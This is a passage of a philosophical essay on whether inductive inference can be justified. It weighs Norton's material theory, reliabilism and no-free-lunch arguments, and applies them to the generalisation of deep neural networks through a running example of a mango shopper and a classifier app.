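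However, the answer of 0.80 comes entirely from the figures 0.99 and 0.04. With 0.6 and 0.4, it would be 0.50. The figures express how strongly each assumption supports the one before it, which she could learn only from experience. A sceptic can ask why she uses one pair of figures and not another, and her reply would begin a new chain. She also cannot state infinitely many reasons, so whatever part of the chain she states ends in an assumption she has not yet supported. Her justification therefore stays local.

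### A place to start

The chain might end in plain observation, which even the sceptic accepts. When Norton first published his material theory in 2003, he suggested that the chain might end in "brute facts of experience". John Worrall, who argued that "the accreditational buck has to stop somewhere", objected that such facts are presumably about particular things, while science contains general claims, so somebody must have made a first generalisation.

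Thomas Kelly made the difficulty more precise by imagining the moment just before someone gains her first piece of inductive knowledge. She then knows only what she has observed and what follows from it by deduction. On the material theory, as Kelly read it, she can take the next step only if she already knows a fact that licenses it. But that fact would itself have to go beyond her observations, so she could not yet know it.

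The shopper's record, for example, has thirty entries such as "mango 1 was yellow, soft, fragrant and good". To infer anything about the thirty-first mango, she needs something like "mangoes alike in feel and smell taste alike", which is not among the entries and does not follow from them. If she started from observations alone, she would not have even a local justification for her prediction. In the preface to his 2024 book, Norton says of Worrall and Kelly, "They were right", meaning that his original account was not good enough.

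Norton also maintains that even a report such as "the ball is red" presupposes general knowledge. If so, nobody may ever have been in the position Kelly describes. But this does not help the shopper, because the general knowledge presupposed by "this mango is a Keitt" is part of what a sceptic wants her to justify.

The starting point must therefore include something general. Russell thought that we must either accept a principle of induction "on the ground of its intrinsic evidence" or give up all justification for our expectations about the future. But people can be wrong about what is evident. Mill relied on the law that every event has an invariable earlier cause and considered it certain, but Norton notes that quantum theory soon undermined it.

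*The Problem of Induction: An Epistemological and Methodological Response* (2004), a doctoral dissertation at Fordham University, defends another version of this idea. It argues that the assumptions behind induction can be justified by something other than inference. It also holds that inquiry requires us to assume that "reality is significantly knowable, and significantly knowable by us".

If the shopper's assumptions had this status, her local support would become global, because a global justification has to justify every assumption but does not have to include an *argument* for each one. It is hard to show, however, that her particular assumptions qualify. The claim that reality is knowable does not favour ignoring colour over ignoring feel. If she may accept "colour makes no difference" without argument, a rival could claim the same right for "feel makes no difference", and the two would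 disagree about the green mango. A sceptic can ask what distinguishes these assumptions, and the obvious answers rely on experience with other mangoes.

Some philosophers would supply the missing general knowledge from truths we know independently of experience. Immanuel Kant held that we know certain substantive truths about the world in this way. Norton considers adding such truths to his account but rejects the idea, as he also rejects adding a universal logic of induction.

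### A network of findings

Norton's own answer to Worrall and Kelly is that inquirers can provisionally assume the general claim they need. He compares this to building an arch. No stone can stay up until its neighbours are in place, so the builders support the stones with a wooden frame and remove it when the arch is complete. In science, provisional hypotheses serve as the frame. An inquirer who uses one takes on an "inductive debt", which she has to repay by finding independent support for the hypothesis.

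The shopper could proceed like this:

1. She supposes, without evidence, that colour makes no difference to taste.
2. Given that hypothesis, her thirty mangoes support the rule "soft and fragrant".
3. She looks for independent support for the hypothesis, for example by tasting pairs of mangoes that differ only in colour.
4. If she finds none, she has to treat her original inference as unwarranted.

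Astronomers relied for centuries on assumptions they had yet to justify, because they could not directly measure distances to the planets. The Ptolemaic system, which put the earth at the centre, yielded distances on the hypothesis that the spheres carrying the planets were packed as closely as possible. Nobody found independent support for this. Copernicus's hypothesis that the planets circle the sun also yielded distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it.

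Hypotheses can support each other, so the support for a hypothesis does not have to come from further back in a chain. Norton thinks Sober overlooked this when he concluded that the demand for justification can never end. Archaeologists, for instance, use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating, and use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical records. The physicists' law of conservation of energy and the chemists' law of conservation of mass now support each other in the same way.

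A network like this contains circles, so Norton needs a way to tell harmful circles from harmless ones. He thinks a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves open what we should accept. Wesley Salmon's story of a crystal gazer, which Norton retells, is an example of the second kind. When asked why anyone should trust his predictions, the gazer looks into his crystal and announces that crystal gazing will succeed and that science is about to have "a very bad run of luck". As with Salmon's rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened, the trouble is that too many methods can support themselves.

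According to Norton, scientists deal with both kinds of harm in the ordinary course of research. They revise something when they find a contradiction, and they look for more evidence when what they have leaves a question open. If no possible evidence could settle the question, he concludes that it was not a factual question.

He also uses Maxwell's equations, in which changes in the electric field affect the magnetic field and vice versa, to argue that some circles are harmless. This example is weaker than the one about dating, because a sceptic can accept that two physical quantities depend on each other and still deny that two claims can justify each other.

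The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Thorn object that the assumptions behind material inductions have to become more and more general. In the mango example, the assumptions might first cover the Keitts at this stall, then all Keitts, all cultivated varieties, all living things, and finally nature as a whole, which would bring the shopper back to the uniformity principle. Schurz and Thorn prefer to stop the regress with the optimality of meta-induction, which gives a reason to use a method but not by itself a reason to believe its predictions. Even so, their paper *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction* presents the material theory and meta-induction as complementary.

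Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, replies that Schurz and Thorn constructed their series themselves and that real science has no such hierarchy. The shopper's evidence about Keitts could come from the chemistry of plant pigments, which is not a more general claim about mangoes. He compares the remaining doubt to that of a novice engineer who has checked that every beam in a building is properly supported but still worries that it will fall down. He writes that accepting the support for each scientific claim while doubting the whole is "to ask for justification while ignoring its presence".

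This is a good reply to the claim that the series must end in the uniformity principle. The comparison with the engineer is less convincing, because an engineer can tell whether a beam has support without assuming that the other beams will hold tomorrow. The shopper's evidence supports her claim about colour only if certain other claims are true, and those claims are supported in the same way.

A sceptic can also ask whether the same observations could support a rival network. Norton answers that competition between networks is unstable. New evidence that favours one network adds to the facts its inferences can rely on and weakens the other network, so the advantage grows. In his 2024 book he illustrates this with dowsing, the practice of searching for underground water with a rod. Dowsers and their critics disagreed for four centuries about the theory of dowsing and whether it worked, until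 the critics' successes reinforced one another and dowsing became a pseudoscience.

His answer covers rivals that disagree about something we can already check. But suppose someone takes all of present science and adds "until next Friday, and the reverse afterwards" to every general claim. The altered claims fit every observation so far, and they support one another in the same way as the originals. By Saturday we will know whether they are wrong, but the sceptic can then choose a later date. Norton cannot dismiss the disagreement as not factual, because each rival can be tested. Yet the test always comes too late for the prediction in question. Norton would add that the altered claims license inferences only if they are true. That is correct on his theory, but the sceptic is asking whether they are true.

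A network greatly improves the shopper's position, because if colour did matter, many findings about Keitts, pigments and ripening would probably be wrong too. Whether her support is now global depends on whether claims can justify one another when none has a justification of its own. If they can, a mature science comes close to a global justification. A Humean denies that they can, and the altered network gives some reason to agree.

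### Reliability without an argument

So far the shopper has looked for reasons she could give her friend. *Externalists* about justification deny that she needs them, because they think facts she has no access to can justify her belief. The best-known version of externalism, *reliabilism*, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, roughly one that mostly leads to true beliefs.

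In 1984 James van Cleve used reliabilism to defend an inference that Hume had ruled out. Its premise is that most of the inductions someone has made from true premises have had true conclusions. Its conclusion is that most inductions from true premises have true conclusions. This is an induction about induction, but "induction is reliable" is not a premise. If induction is in fact reliable, the inference comes from a reliable process, so a reliabilist can count its conclusion as justified. Van Cleve did not expect everyone to agree that this avoids a circle.

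In *Epistemic Benefits of the Material Theory of Induction*, de Grefte relies on a more modest claim and argues that a reliabilist does not need van Cleve's inference. Hume showed that we cannot give a good argument for induction, but it does not follow that induction is unreliable, and only its reliability matters to a reliabilist.

Imagine two shoppers with exactly the same memories and thoughts. The first lives in a world where stalls mostly keep their suppliers, and the second in a world where they mostly don't. An *internalist* thinks that justification depends only on a person's mental life, and so would say the shoppers are equally justified in expecting another good mango. A reliabilist would say that only the first shopper is justified, although neither can tell which world she is in.

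Norton thinks that van Cleve's premise is probably false, because people are naturally poor at induction. They see patterns where there are none, and when an illness clears up they credit whatever treatment they were trying. Scientific methods exist partly to correct these habits. Norton also argues that reliabilists who want to *know* that a method will stay reliable can only point to its record, which is circular in the way Hume described. If they cannot show that it will stay reliable, he considers the mere possibility that it is reliable "irrelevant".

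De Grefte replies in effect that Norton is an externalist too. On the material theory, the inference about bismuth is good because chemical elements are generally uniform, whether or not the chemist knows this. Many people are presumably justified by experience in believing that water boils at 100 °C, but few could state the facts that support the generalisation. Norton gives the answer he gave Weintraub, that his theory is about logic and not belief, and adds that internalists can use it by finding out the relevant facts.

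This answer weakens his case against the reliabilists. If unknown reliability is irrelevant to someone who wants to know what to believe, then unknown facts about elements are irrelevant too. But if the shopper has to find out those facts, the regress continues.

The reliabilist answer also has to be specific to the case, because empirical risk minimisation is neither reliable nor unreliable until someone supplies a model. Whether the shopper's process is reliable therefore depends on the same facts about mangoes that her friend asked about.

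If those facts are favourable, and reliable processes also produced her beliefs about Keitts and the stallholder, reliabilism implies that her prediction and the assumptions behind it are all justified. This would meet the definition of global justification. But reliabilism gives her no reason to think the facts are favourable. A sceptic can accept everything de Grefte says and still ask which of the two worlds she lives in.

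### Whether experience or evolution could have taught us how to learn

A reliabilist might add that if our ways of generalising are reliable, this is no accident, because people learn which biases work and natural selection removed creatures whose biases worked badly. These explanations would end the regress only if experience alone could produce a good bias.

The "Meta-No Free Lunch" theorem in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* rules this out for learning. The proof treats each whole problem as a single case. With twelve stalls, learning what stalls are like is an ordinary classification problem with twelve cases and 256 possible labels, so the usual counting applies. If the shopper knows the labellings at nine stalls, the other three have 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations of labellings. Each of the 256 labellings at the tenth stall occurs in exactly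 65,536 of these combinations.

She needs a bias about how stalls resemble one another, and that bias is no easier to learn. She could try to learn it by comparing whole markets, but the same theorem would apply to markets.

Evolution does not require anyone to reason, so it seems more promising. But selection did not improve responses to new inputs in the toy population of Ebtekar and colleagues, which began with every possible set of responses in equal numbers. In their worked version, inputs and responses are each numbered from 0 to 18, and a creature survives the day only if its response matches the input.

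Suppose the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. One creature in 6,859 survives all three, but there are still 19¹⁶ (about 288 quintillion) different sets of responses among the survivors. If the next input is 0, the survivors split equally among the 19 possible responses.

The result changes if some sets of responses are more common at the start. One simple rule is to copy the input. A less obvious rule, which Ebtekar and colleagues also discuss, is to calculate

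x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

and respond with the remainder after division by 19. When x is 4, 8 or 11, one of the brackets is zero, so this rule also copies the input. For all sixteen other inputs it gives a wrong response. For example, it responds to 0 with 9.

The table shows what happens if one creature in a thousand follows a special rule at the start and the rest are as before. In the last row, one in a thousand follows each rule.

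| Starting population | Survivors of 4, 8 and 11 that follow a special rule | Share of those survivors that also survive input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | none to speak of | 5% |
| Some copy the input | 87% | 88% |
| Some follow the other rule | 87% | 0.7% |
| Some follow each rule | 47% for each | 47% |

Selection makes a rare rule common if the rule has fit the inputs so far, whether or not it is about to fail. In the third row, selection leaves the population much worse off than chance would. In the last row, the fourth day eliminates the wrong rule, but other sets of responses agree with copying on the first four inputs and differ on the fifth.

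Choosing a small model would not favor one of the two rules over the other either. Copying is one of 361 rules of the form ax + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 18 and the response is again the remainder after division by 19. The other rule is one of 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. These two models, like the shopper's, are the same size and so have the same guarantee.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not think that life on earth started from a uniform population. Molecules can form simple computing machines, so creatures that follow simple rules were probably more common from the start. If simple rules also mostly succeed in the world, that would explain why evolution produced good learners. This explanation may well be correct, and an externalist could add that it makes our habits of induction reliable.

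It does not give the shopper a new reason. Her evidence about molecules and early life is inductive, and so is her belief that the same rules will keep working. A sceptic can ask why our inherited biases should suit tomorrow's inputs as well as they suited yesterday's. In the third row of the table, the creatures that follow the special rule make no mistakes for three days, and all of them die on the fourth.

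## Deep learning, where method and model are hard to separate

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture fixes how the weights combine with the input, and each setting of the weights gives one classifier. The architecture therefore determines a model, just as ignoring colour did for the shopper. Deep learning uses networks with several layers of weights, often with millions of weights or more. Training usually works by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights, uses a few training examples at a time, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them.

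Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of learning algorithms requires the user to supply a model that she has reason to think contains a good classifier. A large network almost certainly contains one, but the problem is that it also contains nearly every other classifier.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how poorly the standard theory fits such networks. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. They trained each network once with the true labels and once after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives the results for two networks of similar size. One, Inception, applies the same small sets of weights across the whole picture, while the other, a plain network, has no structure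 designed for images.

| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

Both networks memorised all 50,000 random labels, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing because random labels leave nothing to learn. Networks also fitted the training set perfectly when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. The usual precautions against memorising made little difference to the results on true labels. Using two of them raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%.

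These results rule out the explanation that the guarantee for empirical risk minimisation suggests. Its proof limits the gap between risk and training error for every classifier in the model at once, whatever the distribution. Random labels are one such distribution, and they produced a gap of about 0.9, so any limit of this kind for this network and 50,000 examples must be at least about 0.9. Such a limit is no help with the true labels, because guessing among ten classes already has a risk of 0.9. The formula with ln|F| gives an even higher limit of about 19, since Inception has at most 2 to the power 52.8 million classifiers if each weight is stored in 32 bits.

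Training reached the classifiers that memorise noise. This is evidence against the idea that training can reach only a small part of this enormous model, and that a better limit therefore applies to that part.

Statisticians had long advised choosing a model of middling size, since a small one may contain no good classifier and a large one can fit accidents of the sample. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) enlarged a model step by step and measured its error on new handwritten digits. The error fell and then rose, as statisticians would expect, reaching a peak where the model was just large enough to fit every training example. But then it fell again, typically below its earlier low, a pattern they named *double descent*. For a network trained on 4,000 digits in ten classes, the peak came at about 40,000 weights.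 Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that physicists had described double descent by 1989 and that simple linear methods show it too.

Belkin and his co-authors attribute the second descent to the wider choice of fits that a larger model offers. At the peak, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the data, so the fit is often jagged. A larger model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, some of them smoother. In one example, they drew a curve through ten points, first with 40 adjustable coefficients and then with 4,000. A measure of the size of the coefficients, which is lower for smoother curves, fell from about 695 to 159. Sterkenburg and other philosophers call it *benign interpolation* when a method fits its training data perfectly and still predicts well.

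### How training chooses among perfect fits

The instruction "return the classifier with the fewest mistakes" is incomplete when many classifiers make none. The shopper's full model of 256 rules contains four that fit her record, and the guarantee applies equally to all four. A network can fit its data in vastly more ways, so something other than the data must determine which fit the user gets.

A small linear example shows how the training procedure can do this. Suppose a method predicts a number by multiplying two features by two weights and adding the results. Its only training example has features (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example perfectly, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the example's features. If it starts from (0, 0), it can move only along the line through (1, 2), and it ends at (1, 2)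 because no other point on that line fits. For a new case with features (1, 0), these weights predict 1, whereas (3, 1) would predict 3 and (5, 0) would predict 5. Nothing in the model favours (1, 2) over the other weights that fit, so the preference comes entirely from the training procedure.

These are also the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the example. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent started at zero always finds the smallest weights that fit the data perfectly in linear problems like this one. But they add that the size of the weights is a poor predictor of performance on new data. On images of handwritten digits, one way of preparing the images raised the size of the weights from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

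Researchers disagree about how much of a deep network's bias comes from training. Wilson thinks the architecture matters more. He cites experiments with "guess and check", which draws weights at random until a setting fits the data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as ones trained by gradient descent. He thinks this is because, among the settings that fit, those that predict well vastly outnumber the rest. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) likewise reports that random sampling and gradient descent find roughly the same functions with roughly the same frequency. The results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that architecture matters, since two networks of similar size fitted the same photographs perfectly but differed by 33 percentage points in accuracy on new ones.

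On either view, the user of a deep network cannot easily give the justification that Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe. The set of functions is too large for the guarantee to be informative, and her preference among them comes from the architecture, starting weights and training procedure together. She could treat this preference as a Bayesian prior, but nobody chose it to express their beliefs about photographs. Nobody can write it out in full either, so she would first have to find out which functions it favours.

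### A preference for simple functions

Several groups have concluded that deep learning favours simple functions. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Solomonoff induction is based on the same idea.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on a problem much like the shopper's. Seven yes/no features give 128 possible cases. The researchers trained networks on 64 of these until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 18 quintillion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. Widening the range of the random starting weights weakened the networks' bias towards simplicity without changing the architecture. Networks with the weaker bias did significantly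 worse when the true function was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was very complex.

The weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as an average function. This was not enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions were still more probable in total. In the networks that did well, the probability of each function roughly halved with each extra bit, which cancelled the growth in their number. Because the researchers varied the bias itself, the experiment is good evidence that the bias causes the success, although the problem is tiny compared with recognising photographs.

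A bias towards simplicity helps only if the right answers are simple. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that in practice they usually are. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets to well below their original size, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small picture, and gave the pictures to a network designed for vision. The network predicted well, although the pictures had no meaningful spatial structure.

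The preference seems to exist before training. Goldblum and colleagues generated short sequences from GPT-2, a text-generating network, with random weights, and found that it produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones. Like Wolpert's earlier critics, they conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build learning systems.

### Whether simplicity guarantees low risk

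In August 2026, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argued in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this explanation has a gap. Learning theory connects success with the simplicity of a *model*, which is simple if it has few ways of fitting arbitrary data. The newer accounts appeal instead to the simplicity of an individual function. Sterkenburg and his co-authors know of no comparable theorem linking that kind of simplicity to low risk, and they write that these accounts rely on the word "simplicity" where a theorem was once used.

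A model can be simple in one of these senses but not the other. A model of sixteen extremely complicated functions has the same guarantee as the shopper's model of sixteen simple ones, because the guarantee depends on the number of functions. Conversely, the curves sin(ax) have a single adjustable number, a, but their VC dimension is infinite. The simplicity of a function also depends on the language used to describe it, which is the difficulty that Solomonoff induction faces.

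The strongest challenge to this argument is a theorem that Wilson had already used to defend the appeal to simplicity. Choose a prior P over a countable list of classifiers before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f on the list then satisfies

risk(f) ≤ training error of f + √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

This limit does apply to individual classifiers. If the prior halves with each extra bit of description, the limit is tighter for classifiers with shorter descriptions. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description has a risk at most 0.08 above its training error. For 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the figure is 0.24. A classifier that has memorised random labels has no short description, so its limit is loose, as it should be. The theorem also has some use for real networks. Wilson reports that researchers used a related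 result to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply to results of this type in a footnote, noting that the limit is tight only if some classifier that fits the data also has a high prior probability. Whether such a classifier exists depends on the learning problem and does not follow from the theorem.

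Their reply seems right, and one can take it further. If someone fixed in advance a code that gave the shortest descriptions to the most convoluted functions, and one of those functions then fitted the 50,000 photographs, the theorem would limit its risk just as tightly. The guarantee holds because the user singled out a few classifiers beforehand and one of them fitted far more data than would be likely by chance. So, given the i.i.d. assumption, the theorem can justify confidence in a classifier once training has produced it, but it does not explain why classifiers that are short in *our* languages are the ones that fit.

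Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to say that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. The second is to say that people make data simple by how they collect and classify them. The third is to look for structure in a particular domain, as Batterman and Woodward do when they trace the success of image networks to statistical regularities in photographs. This last proposal is the most promising, partly because researchers can check it, but it means giving up on a general principle. Teney and colleagues, whom the paper cites, have found that the usual simplicity bias suits images but not some other tasks, such as learning from tables.

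*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* raises a similar question about Goldblum's account. Ebtekar and his co-authors do not dispute that real data have low complexity, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Their answer is accessibility from a person's information vantage point. This limits regret but leaves open whether any accessible method will predict well.

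### What a held-out test can justify

People who use deep networks rarely rely on any of these theorems. They test the trained network on examples left out of its training and count its mistakes. This procedure has its own guarantee, which does not depend on a model.

Suppose the shopper has a phone app that judges a mango from a photograph. A deep network makes the judgement, and she knows nothing about its architecture or training. Someone tries the app on 10,000 fresh mangoes from her stall, and it gets 600 of them wrong. If the app was complete before the test and the i.i.d. assumption holds, each mango is like a toss of a coin whose chance of landing on "wrong" is the app's risk. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, for n test cases and any margin ε,

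probability that measured error and risk differ by ε or more ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n),

which is 0.0136 when n is 10,000. In at least 95% of such tests, the measured error is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the risk. The app's measured error is 6%, so she can estimate its risk, which is still an average over the whole supply, at between 4.6% and 7.4%. With only 100 test mangoes, the margin would be nearly 14 points.

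The formula does not include the number of weights or anything else about how the app was made. It is also Wilson's theorem, applied in both directions, with a prior that gives the app a probability of 1. The model now contains only one classifier, so the test avoids the problem that deep networks pose for empirical risk minimisation's guarantee. The shopper can measure how good this classifier is, so she does not need a reason to think that her model contains a good one.

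However, the app must not depend on the test. A network that had trained on the 10,000 mangoes could memorise them and score 100%. Using the test to choose between finished apps does much less harm. Goldblum and colleagues consider picking the best of 100 million candidates using 20,000 test cases. By their formula, the winner's risk exceeds its measured error by less than 2.4 percentage points, with 99% confidence. (The paper prints 3.4, which appears to be a slip.) The formula applies only if nobody revised the candidates after seeing the results.

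### When the data change

The test removes the assumption about the model but keeps the i.i.d. assumption, which is now the only one that needs justifying. Suppose a tenth of the stall's mangoes next year belong to a new variety, and the app is wrong about all of them. If its risk on the old varieties is still 6%, its overall risk rises to 0.9 × 6% + 10%, or about 15%. The 10,000 test mangoes cannot rule this out, since none of them belonged to the new variety. Testing a million mangoes from this year's supply would shrink the margin to about 0.14 points but not help with next year's supply.

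Such drops do occur. In a 2019 paper, Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger collection. Goldblum and colleagues report that performance fell, although the ranking of the best classifiers stayed essentially the same. Performance could have fallen because researchers had spent years choosing whatever scored well on the original test photographs, but Recht and colleagues concluded that slight differences between the old and new photographs were the more likely cause. The calculation with 100 million candidates supports their conclusion, since it suggests that choosing by test score could account for a few percentage points at most.

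A bias towards simplicity can make a network more vulnerable to such changes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem probably relies on a shortcut, a superficial feature that happens to work for the data at hand. For example, the stallholder might put a red sticker on mangoes from his best grower. An app that had learned the very simple rule "red sticker means good" would pass a test on 10,000 mangoes from that stall, but it would fail as soon as he ran out of red stickers. In both cases the network is biased towards the simpler rule, and whether that helps depends on which features of the data will last.

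Testing the app again every month would not remove the need for the i.i.d. assumption. If its error has stayed near 6% for two years, the shopper has good local grounds to expect about 6% next month, but only if a supply that has been steady so far will remain so.

### Explaining success and trusting the next prediction

Even a full explanation of why deep learning works would not close this gap. Suppose researchers established beyond doubt that the app has succeeded because its network favours simple functions and the taste of the stall's mangoes follows a simple rule. This would explain two years of correct predictions, but it would be just as true if the supplier were going to change tomorrow, so it cannot by itself justify the next prediction. To justify that prediction, she also has to assume that the mangoes will keep following the same rule.

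The same applies to the evidence that real data are simple. Goldblum and colleagues measured existing data sets. To expect the next data set to be simple as well is to generalise from those, and the "Meta-No Free Lunch" theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to that generalisation.

A prediction can also be justified without an explanation. The test on 10,000 mangoes gives the shopper a local justification for relying on the app, even if nobody knows why it works. So we can use deep networks sensibly without filling the gap that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe.

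Still, an explanation can help her see which assumption to worry about. If she knows only the test result, she has to assume that next month's mangoes will resemble this month's in every respect that might affect the app. If she learns that the app relies on red stickers, she can ask the stallholder whether he plans to keep using them. His answer would be evidence about the one regularity her prediction depends on, although she would have to trust him to keep his word.
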